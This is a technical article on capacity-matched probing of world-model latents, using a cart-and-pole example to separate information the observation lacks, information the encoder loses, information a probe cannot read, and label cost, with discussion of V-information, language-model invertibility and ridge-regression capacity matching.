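# Capacity-matched probing for telling what an encoder lost from what the observation never held

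## Why a probe on a latent can fail

A robot or game-playing agent that works from camera images usually plans on a latent, a much shorter list of numbers that a learned function, the encoder, computes from each observation. The observation is everything the encoder receives, including any past frames. A latent world model uses latents to predict how an environment changes under an agent's actions, and its later components receive only the latent, so people who build or audit such systems want to know what the latent contains. They usually use a probe, a small predictor that they train to compute a known quantity, the target, from the latent while the encoder stays frozen.

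If a probe on a latent predicts a quantity well on fresh data, that is fairly good evidence that the latent holds the quantity. A failure is harder to interpret, because the observation may never have held the quantity, the encoder may have dropped it, or the latent may hold it in a form that this probe cannot read. Capacity-matched probing is meant to tell these cases apart. It reduces the observation to the latent's size by some other method, trains a probe of the same size on the result, and compares the two probes' performance. There seems to be no standard protocol under this name, but the parts come from work on probing, the evaluation of representations, and latent world models.

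In this example, a cart with a pole hinged on top slides along a rail. The observation X is one colour image of it, 64 pixels by 64, which makes 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The encoder maps X to a latent Z with d = 32 coordinates. The target Y is the pole's angular velocity, which a simulator can supply exactly. The probe maps those 32 coordinates to a single number and comes from a probe class F, such as all linear functions or all neural networks of a given shape.

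Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image networks and called them probes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings, and notes that people read a probe's failure as a sign that the representation lacks the property or holds it in no useful form. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a world model trained to predict its own next latent, similarly uses linear probes to test whether information is easily accessible and non-linear probes to test whether it is present but entangled. Neither kind of probe tests whether the camera image held the quantity to begin with. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) warns that a weak readout can reflect limited sensor information, and it first measures how well quantities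 can be recovered from the raw observation streams.

### Four parts of one error

Fix a loss, such as squared error, and let the risk of a predictor be its expected loss on fresh data. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, define the Bayes risk as the lowest risk any predictor can reach from a given input V:

R*(V) = inf over all functions ψ of E[ loss(Y, ψ(V)) ]

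The infimum ranges over every function, whatever its size, and no training data enter. Expressed as a score, R*(V) is the ceiling for V. Write R_F(V) for the same quantity when only functions in the class F compete, and R_F,n(V) for the average risk of the function in F that training on n labelled examples delivers. A probe experiment estimates R_F,n(Z), and that risk splits as follows:

R_F,n(Z) = R*(X) + (R*(Z) − R*(X)) + (R_F(Z) − R*(Z)) + (R_F,n(Z) − R_F(Z))

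The equation is an identity because the intermediate quantities cancel. R*(X) measures absent information, which is what the observation leaves undetermined. R*(Z) − R*(X) measures lost information, which the encoder drops. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) uses the established name for this gap, the excess minimum risk. R_F(Z) − R*(Z) measures unreadable information, which the latent holds but no function in F extracts. R_F,n(Z) − R_F(Z) is the label cost, the added risk from having only n examples.

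The closest precedent is the decomposition in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023), which is also a telescoping sum but divides the error at different points. It compares an encoder with the best encoder of the same architecture, not with the observation, and its main text sets the irreducible error to zero. That is a mild assumption for ImageNet, because people assigned its labels by looking at the pictures. For the velocity of a pole in a still image, the same assumption would exclude the error caused by what the image doesn't show. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) separates ambiguity in the observations from loss in the encoder, using the action between two frames as the target.

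If the loss is never negative, all four parts are zero or positive. A probe's success is therefore informative, because the total can be low only if every part is low. When the total is high, it doesn't show how the error is split among the parts. The invented figures below, in squared error for a target with variance 1, give four situations in which an experimenter would record the same result.

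| Situation | Absent | Lost | Unreadable | Label cost | Probe's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, ample labels | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Three frames, encoder discards motion | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Three frames, velocity stored non-linearly, linear probe | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Three frames, good latent, 35 labels | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

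### What the observation leaves undetermined

The cart and pole are a good example because a single image of them lacks the target. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this as a proposition in *Frozen in a Frame*. If the renderer draws a scene from positions alone, without motion blur, and the encoder takes one frame, then the latent is a function of the positions. No encoder, however large, can make a velocity identifiable unless the positions already determine it. They rendered pairs of states with equal positions and opposite velocities in four environments, including the cart and pole. Within each pair, the first frames were identical pixel for pixel, and the trajectories then diverged.

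Their measurements on the released LeWorldModel encoders fit the proposition. Across four benchmarks, linear probes for velocity had an R² (the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains) just below zero, while probes for position on the same latents reached about 0.94 to 0.98. A non-linear probe can fail too. *LeHami* (2026) reports an R² below zero for a pendulum's angular velocity with a nearest-neighbour probe on a single-frame latent. A target that is not identifiable from the observation can still be weakly related to it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, true position alone predicted velocity with an R² of up to about 0.08, so R*(X) can be slightly below the variance of the target.

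Changing the observation does help. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) varied the number of input frames on the cart and pole and reported velocity error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. With one frame, the error was about 130% for both models they tested this way (LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, a world model trained for particular tasks). It was 10 to 11% with three frames, and 1 to 2% when the true velocity was fed in with the images.

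Missing information alone should bring a probe's error to about 100%, because a probe can always output a constant whatever its input. The excess in the 130% result most likely comes from overfitting to accidents of the training episodes.

Zhang and colleagues' linear probes also stayed at chance when they received the latents of three consecutive frames. Their proposition does not cover that case, since three frames do constrain velocity. They attribute the result on one benchmark, a two-link arm, to the data, because random torques change the arm's velocity faster than frames arrive, which limits any estimate from a short window. The near-zero scores on the other benchmarks could come from any of the four parts.

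### What the encoder drops

The lost part cannot be negative because, by the data-processing inequality, processing an observation cannot lower the best achievable risk. If a predictor ψ reaches risk r from the latent Z, then applying the encoder followed by ψ gives a predictor on the observation X with the same risk. The best predictor on X therefore does at least as well as the best predictor on Z, so R*(Z) ≥ R*(X). Xu and Raginsky prove this for any loss and for encoders that add random noise. The better-known version, that Z has no more mutual information with Y than X has, follows when the loss is logarithmic.

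The lowest risk achievable from the latent can equal the lowest achievable from the observation even if the encoder throws away most of the image. For losses under which only the best prediction attains the lowest risk, *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the condition that the best predictor on the latent must agree with the best predictor on the observation for every input that can occur. Whether an encoder has lost anything therefore depends on the target. For example, an encoder that discards the colour of the wall behind the cart loses nothing about the pole.

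The inequality needs two conditions, and probing experiments easily break both. One is that, given X, the latent must have no further connection to the target. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines an encoder on the whole history of observations and actions, with the single frame as a simpler option. A recurrent encoder carries memory between steps, so it can hold a velocity that the current frame lacks. If X is only the current frame, the "lost" part then comes out negative, so X has to include every past frame and action that reached the encoder.

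The other condition is that all predictors are available. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows that the inequality still holds for a restricted set of decision rules if putting the processing step in front of any allowed rule gives another allowed rule. It leaves computational limits to future work. Probe classes generally don't meet this requirement. A linear function placed after a convolutional network is not a linear function of the pixels, so R_F(Z) may be far below R_F(X). Alain and Bengio saw this effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They trained linear probes on channel averages, so the probes for all blocks with 1,024 channels had the same number of inputs. Across those blocks, probe error fell from 0.77 at the first to 0.51 at the last, though no block can add information about the image's class. The inequality constrains R*, which nobody measures directly, and does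 not determine which of two probes will score better.

The bound applies to anything computed further downstream, including a model's own predictions. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for agents that choose which of several candidate programs to run. If an agent first predicts how each run would go, and that prediction is independent of the real outcome given the inputs, the agent cannot pick the winner more often than the best rule that decides directly from the same inputs. A corollary extends this to any number of simulated runs, reasoning tokens or parameters. Exceeding the bound requires new evidence, such as the result of training one candidate on part of the data.

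For the cart and pole, this means that a world model can generate ten more frames from one still, and a probe can extract a speed from them, but the frames hold no more evidence about the true speed than the still did. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that a model without memory produced identical rollouts from two states with opposite velocities and the same image. Lee and colleagues note that their theorem compares information, not networks of a given size, so extra computation can still bring a finite predictor closer to the best performance that information allows. In the four-part sum, rollouts may reduce the unreadable part or the part due to limited labels, but they don't change the absent and lost parts.

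Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) make the same distinction without probabilities in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using fibers. Let g be the map from states of the world to observations (the camera) and E the encoder. The fiber of a latent value z is the set of all states s with E(g(s)) = z. Any function of the latent gives the same answer for every state in a fiber, so if the target differs between two of those states, the answer is wrong for at least one of them. Their Proposition 3 adds that two states with the same observation always share a latent, because the latent is a function of the observation. Every fiber of the latent is therefore a union of fibers of the observation, each being the set of states that produce one observation.

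A pole at ten degrees gives the same image whether it is swinging left or right, so every encoder puts those two states in the same fiber. If the encoder also ignores the cart's position on the rail, that fiber grows to include the ten-degree pole at every position. A second encoder on the same image can recover the cart's position, much as a separately trained encoder recovered an obstacle in the safety-filter experiments. It cannot recover the direction of the swing, which requires another frame or a speed sensor.

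Two images share a fiber only if the encoder maps them to exactly the same latent value, and a continuous latent gives almost every image its own value. An encoder may therefore keep all images distinct and still shrink a difference between them to the seventh decimal place. Whether that difference is lost or just unreadable then depends on what counts as usable information.

### What the probe misses

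A probe can fail to decode information that is present, and this is easiest to demonstrate when nothing has been lost. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of the cart and pole through an invertible non-linear map, which preserves all the information. Linear decoding of the state was poor, while non-linear decoding kept an R² of 1. They then trained LeWorldModel on states mixed in this way. The error in decoding positions was about 0.5% of the shuffled-target control with one mixing layer and exceeded 1.5% with two. The observation contained the full state in both conditions, so information missing from the observation cannot explain the increase. The error alone is not enough to determine whether the encoder lost information or stored it in a form that the probe, a network with two hidden layers, read less well. Even a non-linear probe can represent only some functions, so its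 failure does not prove that the latent lacks the target.

Across 169 image encoders, Dubois and colleagues found that the error from training linear probes on finite data has become the largest of the four error components they measured. This error can change which of two encoders scores higher, even when their latents stay the same. One encoder beat another by 76% to 74% accuracy when the probes had all the ImageNet labels, but lost by 37% to 63% when they had three examples per class.

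### Why the full image is not a fair comparison

When a probe on the latent fails, an obvious check is to train the same kind of probe on the image. If that one succeeds, the image held the target. If it fails too, the information was not necessarily absent, because the two probes differ greatly in size. A linear probe has 33 parameters on the latent and 12,289 on the image. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, the shape Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used, has about 12,500 on the latent and 1.58 million on the image. With a few thousand labels, the linear probe on pixels has more weights than examples and can generally fit the training data perfectly even when the targets are shuffled. Alain and Bengio warned that probe measurements are meaningless in that regime and proposed reducing the number of features first.

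The difference R_F,n(Z) − R_F,n(X) includes the information the encoder lost, which the experimenter wants to measure. It also includes differences in the error from what probes in F cannot read and in the error from having only n labels. With many inputs and few labels, the image's error from limited labels can outweigh the other terms. A good encoder may then appear to have created information, and a target that is plainly in the image may appear to be absent from it. Training a large dedicated model on the raw input, which Belinkov lists among the "skyline" comparisons, helps to estimate R*(X), but it gives the image a stronger predictor than the latent had.

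The matched comparison takes the other route. Some method other than the encoder under test compresses the image to a reduced observation U, again with 32 coordinates, and U then gets the same probe class, the same labels and the same tuning as Z. The difference between the two probes is

R_F,n(Z) − R_F,n(U) = (R*(Z) − R*(U)) + (difference in what is unreadable) + (difference in label cost)

The absent part, R*(X), cancels here, as it does in any comparison of two inputs computed from the same observation. Matching is meant to equalise the error from having only n labels, which should be roughly the same for two probes with equally many inputs, parameters and examples. The agreement is approximate because this error also depends on how the numbers in Z and U are distributed. Matching does not equalise the unreadable parts, since one probe class can suit the coordinates of U and not those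 of Z. U also reduces the observation to 32 numbers, so R*(U) can exceed R*(X) by as much as any encoder's loss.

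## Deciding what counts as lost

A matched comparison should detect lost information, which the four-part sum defines as R*(Z) − R*(X). Read strictly, that difference is often zero, even for encoders nobody would want to use. Suppose an encoder is deterministic and injective, meaning it gives each possible observation its own latent. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the observation from the latent and then apply the best predictor for observations. R*(Z) therefore equals R*(X), and the encoder has lost nothing about any target.

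Injectivity on the inputs that occur is a weak requirement. At 8 bits per number, an image of the cart and pole takes 98,304 bits, while a latent with 32 single-precision coordinates holds 1,024, so no encoder can separate all possible images of that size. But the simulator's still images vary only with the cart's position and the pole's angle, and 32 coordinates have ample room to separate them. Even an encoder with random weights would probably give nearly all of them different latents, and would then count as almost lossless.

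### Injective language models

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong result of this kind for decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models. These models take a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector, the hidden state, at each position. With probability one, no two different prompts have the same hidden state at the last position. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. The activation functions tanh and GELU meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a kink. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step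 sizes between 0 and 1.

For the proof, fix two prompts s and s′, write r(s; θ) for the last hidden state under weights θ, and consider

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic in θ, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. If one choice of weights separates the two prompts, then almost all choices do, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a choice. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights pass that token's vector straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head copies the first mismatched token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore separate the pair with probability one, and since there are only finitely many pairs, the same holds for all of them at once. Training does not undo this, because a gradient step is also a real-analytic map of the weights and cannot flatten a region of weight space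 into a set with no volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues searched 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. The theorem rules out only a distance of exactly zero and sets no minimum above that. It also concerns token sequences, though the argument would probably carry over to many image encoders with smooth activations, since 8-bit images form a finite set too. That extension needs its own proof.

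### Getting the input back

Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right through the hidden states of one layer. The state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so once the algorithm has the first t − 1 tokens, it runs the model on candidates for the next one until a candidate reproduces the observed state. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, and recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT needs the model's weights and the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but they leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

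Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2, also with the states at all positions. They adjusted a free vector by gradient descent until it reproduced the observed state, and only then chose a nearby token. On ten-token web texts, they recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when they checked up to 2,000 candidates per position, which took roughly 15 seconds per token. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many gradient steps, they recovered 97.5%, at roughly 27 seconds per token. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison at 0.65 seconds per token, so the errors came from the search, not from missing information.

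Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, objects that the linear maps, normalisation and attention inside a transformer are not injective on arbitrary inputs. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only prompts, not every vector that could be fed to a layer. Badger also accepts that models are almost always injective on a finite dataset, but finds it more useful to call a model "invertible" when someone can find and run the inverse with a feasible amount of compute, set at about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor.

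The last hidden state does badly by that standard. Badger froze several models and trained a decoder to rebuild texts of 512 tokens from that one vector. The decoder identified 5.0% of tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% from an untrained one. It identified 33.5% from a transformer trained to reproduce its own input, and 77% from another architecture with the same training. Badger concludes that language models' embeddings contain little information about their input. That doesn't follow in the strict sense, because the decoder is itself a probe and may have missed information that was there. The result is good evidence for the narrower claim that a decoder of this kind, with this much compute, recovers little from the vectors of next-token models and much more from those of models trained to reproduce their input.

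Noise changes the strict answer as well as the practical one, because it makes neighbouring latents overlap. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes exactly from clean hidden states. Recovery fell to zero when Bell added Gaussian noise to each coordinate, with more noise where the model's predictions were less sensitive. Similarly, SIPIT's guarantee holds only when the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

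### Mutual information as the aim of probing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, hold that a probe estimates mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the target that comes from knowing the representation:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe an outcome. If a probe q outputs probabilities, its average log loss is never below H(Y | Z), so H(Y) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information I(Y; Z). A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the best probe available, however complex. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because they worried, as Hewitt and Liang did, that a strong probe might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes. Pimentel and colleagues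 reply that, for mutual information, learning the task is the same as revealing what the representation encodes.

Their main example is BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word from the whole sentence. If all these vectors are unique, one can recover the sentence from them, so they carry exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does, which is the most any representation of it can carry. Probing would then teach researchers about language but nothing about BERT. They assume the vectors are unique and, in a footnote, set aside the limited precision of floating-point numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved the corresponding property for decoder-only models, a class that doesn't include BERT.

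The experiments in the same paper show that a probe's estimate can differ from this quantity. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They assume that a word's identity can be determined from its BERT vector, which implies that BERT carries at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText. Yet their estimates of that information were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. They attribute this to finite training data and urge researchers to formalise how easily a probe can extract a property.

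### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues had just proposed such a measure. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), they replace the ideal predictor with the best one in a restricted class. They call the result V-information, where V is their symbol for the probe class F. Each probe f in F outputs a probability distribution over the target, either from an input or from a blank input ∅:

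H_F(Y | Z) = inf over f in F of E[ −log f[Z](Y) ]

H_F(Y | ∅) = inf over f in F of E[ −log f[∅](Y) ]

I_F(Z → Y) = H_F(Y | ∅) − H_F(Y | Z)

The difference is how much the latent improves on the best guess a probe in F can make without it. If a probe in F can output some distribution, F must also contain a probe that outputs that distribution for every input. This lets probes ignore their input, which keeps I_F from being negative.

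With log loss, H_F(Y | Z) equals R_F(Z). If F contains every function, I_F equals mutual information. If F consists of Gaussian predictions with variance 1/2 and a mean that is linear in Z, then I_F, measured with natural logarithms, is the target's variance times the linear probe's R². The R² of a linear probe trained with ample labels therefore estimates usable information.

Processing can raise this quantity. Encrypted messages may have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but an analyst without the key can't use any of it until the messages are decrypted. In a simpler case, X consists of two independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is their product. Neither sign correlates with Y, so the best linear probe on X outputs a constant and has an R² of 0. If an encoder multiplies the signs, a linear probe on the resulting latent reaches an R² of 1. The mutual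 information with Y is one bit both before and after encoding. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such an encoder makes existing information more usable without creating any.

An encoder can also make information less usable to one class of probes while keeping it available to another. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) presents a variant of LeWorldModel that predicts several future latents in parallel. Gao and Xu probed both models on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. When linear probes predicted the block's angle, their mean squared error was 0.314 on the new model's latents and 0.187 on LeWorldModel's. With small neural networks as probes, the error was lower on the new model's latents, at 0.009 compared with 0.021.

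Gao and Xu infer that their encoder retains the angle but sometimes entangles it with other quantities instead of organising it linearly. This is sound for the latent itself, since a network could not predict the angle this well on unseen examples if the latent lacked it. Their explanation, that the training objective forces the encoder to preserve fine physical detail, is more speculative. The weaker linear readout did not visibly harm planning, which doesn't use a linear probe. Both models succeeded in 96% of PushT trials on the seed they shared. Which encoder "lost" more of the angle therefore depends on the class of probe used to measure it.

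*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites as a strength of V-information that it puts many comparisons on one scale, in bits. For a matched comparison the blank terms cancel, and I_F(Z → Y) − I_F(U → Y) equals R_F(U) − R_F(Z). But bits usable by a linear probe are not equivalent to bits usable by a network, so a total in bits must still be reported with its probe class.

### When labels are scarce

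V-information uses the best probe in the class, which an experimenter could identify only with unlimited data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure instead what an agent can extract after seeing a labelled dataset D_n of n examples. The agent starts with a prior over the probe's parameters and updates it on D_n. Their Bayesian mutual information is

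I(Z → Y | D_n) = H(Y | D_n) − H(Y | Z, D_n)

where each H is now the agent's expected log loss on fresh data, without and with the latent. The data-processing inequality fails for this quantity, and it can be negative. In their example an agent believes that two unrelated variables tend to match. With two equally likely classes, it gives a match a probability of 2/3 and pays 1.085 bits per case instead of 1, so the extra input costs it 0.085 bits.

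Under standard conditions, as n grows, the measure approaches mutual information if the agent's prior allows for the true distribution, and V-information if it does not. The dispute about what probes measure therefore maps onto the four-part sum. Under log loss, mutual information corresponds to R*, V-information to R_F, and the Bayesian measure to R_F,n.

Two of Pimentel and Cotterell's results show how much the label count matters. For part-of-speech tagging, they compared fastText's word vectors with vectors assigned to each English word at random and then fixed. Either vector identifies the word, so the mutual information with the tag is the same, but probes on the random vectors extracted far less at first and caught up slowly as the labels increased. When the task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT and its relatives gave negative information with few labels,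 while fastText gave positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell blame overfitting in high-dimensional representations. They call limiting the probe class arbitrary and prefer to limit the data instead. Limiting the class is less arbitrary for a world model, because the design of the component that will read the latent is often known.

### A digit in the fourth decimal place

An invented latent makes the differences concrete. Let P be the cart's position in steps of 0.001 from 0.000 to 0.999, and let the target Y be a digit from 0 to 9, with both uniform and independent of each other. The encoder sets the first coordinate to

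z₁ = P + Y / 10,000

and the other coordinates carry nothing about P or Y. A position of 0.274 and a digit of 6 give z₁ = 0.2746.

The encoder has lost nothing, because a function that picks out the fourth decimal of z₁ returns Y exactly. The mutual information is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If we keep the encoder's weights the same but round z₁ to two decimals, with halves going up, the rounded value depends only on P. For example, every value from 0.2740 to 0.2749 becomes 0.27. Since P is independent of Y, the mutual information is now exactly zero and no probe can beat a constant guess.

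Without rounding, a linear probe is still useless. The digit accounts for only about 0.00000008 of the coordinate's variance of 0.083, which gives an R² of about one in a million. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 128 units can do little better, because its output can change slope at most 128 times along one coordinate, while Y as a function of z₁ is a sawtooth with 1,000 teeth. A lookup table that memorises labelled values can read the digit if it has enough labels. Of the 10,000 possible values, 1,000 random labels cover about 9.5% and 50,000 cover about 99.3%.

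The rounding can be unintentional. The half-precision format stores a number in 16 bits, so neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. Storing the latents in this format to save disk space therefore blurs the digit.

### Stating a claim of loss

Before measuring, an experimenter should fix the probe class, the precision at which the latent is read, and the number of labels. The intended use determines most of these choices. If a linear layer will read the latent, the probes should be linear, and an entangled target counts as missing for that purpose. If a network will read it, the probes should be networks of similar size. An auditor who wants to know what a determined reader could recover from a latent needs the strongest inverter available.

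We can account for limited precision by replacing Z in the four-part sum with Z̃, the latent as its reader receives it after any rounding or noise. The lost part becomes R*(Z̃) − R*(X), which can be positive even for an injective encoder. The storage format sets one natural noise level. In a world model, the prediction error sets another, because a planner works on predicted latents and can make little use of differences smaller than the typical error. The noise level should be a fraction of each coordinate's standard deviation. Otherwise, multiplying the latent by 1,000 would move a difference from the fourth decimal place to the first and appear to restore the target.

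The experimenter should train the probe on as many labels as the later component will have. To measure what the latent contains regardless of which component will use it, the experimenter can instead add labels until the probe's score stops rising.

More limited claims then replace "The encoder lost the pole's angular velocity." The figures below are invented for one encoder that receives three frames, with the same precision or relative noise applied to Z and U.

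| Probe class | Latent as read | Labels | R² from Z | R² from U | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Half precision | 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.71 | A linear readout gets much less of the velocity from Z than from U |
| Small network | Half precision | 5,000 | 0.88 | 0.90 | Z holds the velocity, in a form that linear probes cannot read |
| Small network | Noise at 5% of each coordinate's spread | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.86 | At this noise level, such a network gets little of the velocity from Z |

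All three rows can be true of the same encoder. The last row suggests that the encoder stores the velocity in differences too small to survive the noise. To call the velocity lost at that noise level, the experimenter would still have to show that larger probes trained on more labels also fail on the noisy latent.

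## Matching the capacity of the two probes

In a matched comparison, we attribute the gap between two probes to their inputs, which is fair only if both probes can fit their data equally well. For a linear probe trained by least squares, giving the latent Z and the reduced observation U the same number of coordinates, d, is nearly enough. A penalty on the weights can make the capacities unequal again, and with neural networks, a comparison at a single size can be misleading.

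### What extra coordinates cost a linear probe

A linear probe on d coordinates has d weights and an intercept, so equal dimension means equal numbers of parameters and equal VC dimension. VC dimension is a standard measure of the flexibility of a class of yes-or-no classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, and for linear classifiers it is d + 1. A linear probe can therefore produce every labelling of 33 suitably placed points when its input is 32 coordinates, and of 12,289 when its input is the 12,288 numbers of the cart-and-pole image.

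For regression, a formula gives the cost of extra coordinates. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the target is a linear function of them plus independent noise with variance σ². The experimenter fits d weights, without an intercept, to n independent examples. If A is the n × d matrix of training inputs, the noise gives the fitted weights an error with covariance σ²(AᵀA)⁻¹. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the average of (AᵀA)⁻¹ over training sets is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). On a fresh input, the weight error therefore adds σ² × trace(ΣΣ⁻¹)/(n − d − 1) to the squared prediction error, and the trace equals d. The expected risk is

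R_F,n = σ² × (1 + d/(n − d − 1))

as long as n is greater than d + 1. Here σ² is R_F, the lowest risk a linear probe could reach, and the remainder is the label cost in the four-part sum. As a percentage of σ², the label cost is:

| Coordinates | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 192 (the size of LeWorldModel's latent) | 23.8% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 100.2% | 5.3% |
| 900 | 909% | 9.9% |

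The earlier example of a good latent with 35 labels follows this formula. Its other three parts add up to 0.05, so the label part is 0.05 × 32/2 = 0.80.

Unequal dimension can by itself produce a gap between the two probes' R². Suppose two inputs are equally informative to a linear probe, each leaving a noise variance of 0.40 in a target with variance 1. With 1,000 labels, the expected R² is 0.59 for an input with 32 coordinates and 0.20 for one with 500. With 10,000 labels, the values are 0.60 and 0.58.

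With equal d and n, the formula multiplies both risks by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays correct. The formula also doesn't depend on the covariance Σ, because least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of coordinates. But d has to be the number of linearly independent coordinates. If an encoder has collapsed and its 32 coordinates all depend linearly on 5 numbers, least squares in effect fits 5 weights, which raises the risk by 0.5% at 1,000 labels. Similarly, n has to count independent examples. Successive frames of an episode resemble each other, so 10,000 frames may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent examples. With 300 examples, fitting 32 coordinates raises the risk by 12%.

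### Ridge regression

Experimenters often add a penalty that keeps the weights small. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ is the penalty. Its effect depends on how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The covariance matrix of the inputs has d eigenvalues e₁ to e_d, which are the variances along d perpendicular directions. Ridge regression takes the least-squares fit and multiplies its part along direction i by eᵢ/(eᵢ + λ). The sum of these factors is the effective degrees of freedom:

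df(λ) = Σ eᵢ/(eᵢ + λ)

This number replaces d as the measure of capacity. Suppose all 32 eigenvalues of Z are 1, while U has 16 eigenvalues of 1 and 16 of 0.01. With a penalty of 1, the probe on Z has 32 × 0.5 = 16 degrees of freedom. The probe on U has 16 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.0099, or about 8.2, which is about half the capacity at the same dimension and penalty. Real comparisons can easily have a similar gap, because LeWorldModel's training pushes its latents towards equal variance in every direction, while the variances of images' principal components usually fall steeply.

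The penalty can greatly lower the score. If the target depends only on one direction with variance e, without noise, then with ample labels and a penalty of λ, R² is 1 − (λ/(e + λ))². At a penalty of 1, R² is 0.75 for a direction with variance 1 and 0.02 for a direction with variance 0.01, although both contain the target exactly. At a penalty of 0.001, both scores exceed 0.99.

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data. This helps with differences in units but leaves correlations in place. Two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.99 still have eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01. Whitening rotates and rescales the inputs until every eigenvalue is 1, so a given penalty leaves both probes with d/(1 + λ) degrees of freedom.

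Whitening magnifies directions in which an input barely varies, including directions that hold only rounding error. The experimenter should therefore apply any rounding or noise that is part of the claim before whitening, and whiten Z and U by the same rule. If the later component receives the latent at its original scale, whitening also makes the probe less like that component, so the standardised result is worth reporting too.

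The best penalty also depends on the number of labels and on how strongly the target relates to each direction, so each input needs its own penalty. A penalty chosen on Z and reused on U favours Z. A search over 50 penalties will tend to find a better one than a search over 5, so both searches should try the same number of candidates, cover the same range of degrees of freedom, and use the same validation episodes. Only the chosen probes should be evaluated on the test episodes.

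Matching the degrees of freedom instead of tuning doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 raises the probe on U to exactly 16 degrees of freedom. About 14.5 of them belong to the 16 strong directions and 1.5 to the weak ones, whereas the probe on Z spreads its 16 evenly.

To check the capacity of any class of probe, one can train the probe on random targets and measure how much of their variance it explains on its own training data. With 1,000 examples and 32 coordinates, least squares explains 3.2% on average. The two ridge probes with a penalty of 1 explain about 2.4% and 1.2%. If the figures for Z and U differ clearly, the two probes aren't matched in capacity.

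*Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (Lee, Suh and Lee, 2026) uses a well-controlled ridge probe to compare four encoders on PushT, a block-pushing task. The latents and targets were standardised, and the probes were fitted on 100,000 frames, tuned on 10,000 to set the penalty, and tested on 20,000, with no episode in more than one set. For the block's angle, R² was 0.91 on LeWorldModel's latents and 0.66 on those of a variant trained to predict actions by regression. For the pusher's position, R² was 0.94 on LeWorldModel's latents and 0.99 on the variant's. Input size can't explain either gap, because every encoder had 192 coordinates, and with 100,000 independent examples, fitting on a limited number of labels would add only 0.2% to the error. The gaps must come from what the encoders kept or from how they arranged it, and a linear probe alone can't separate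 those two explanations.

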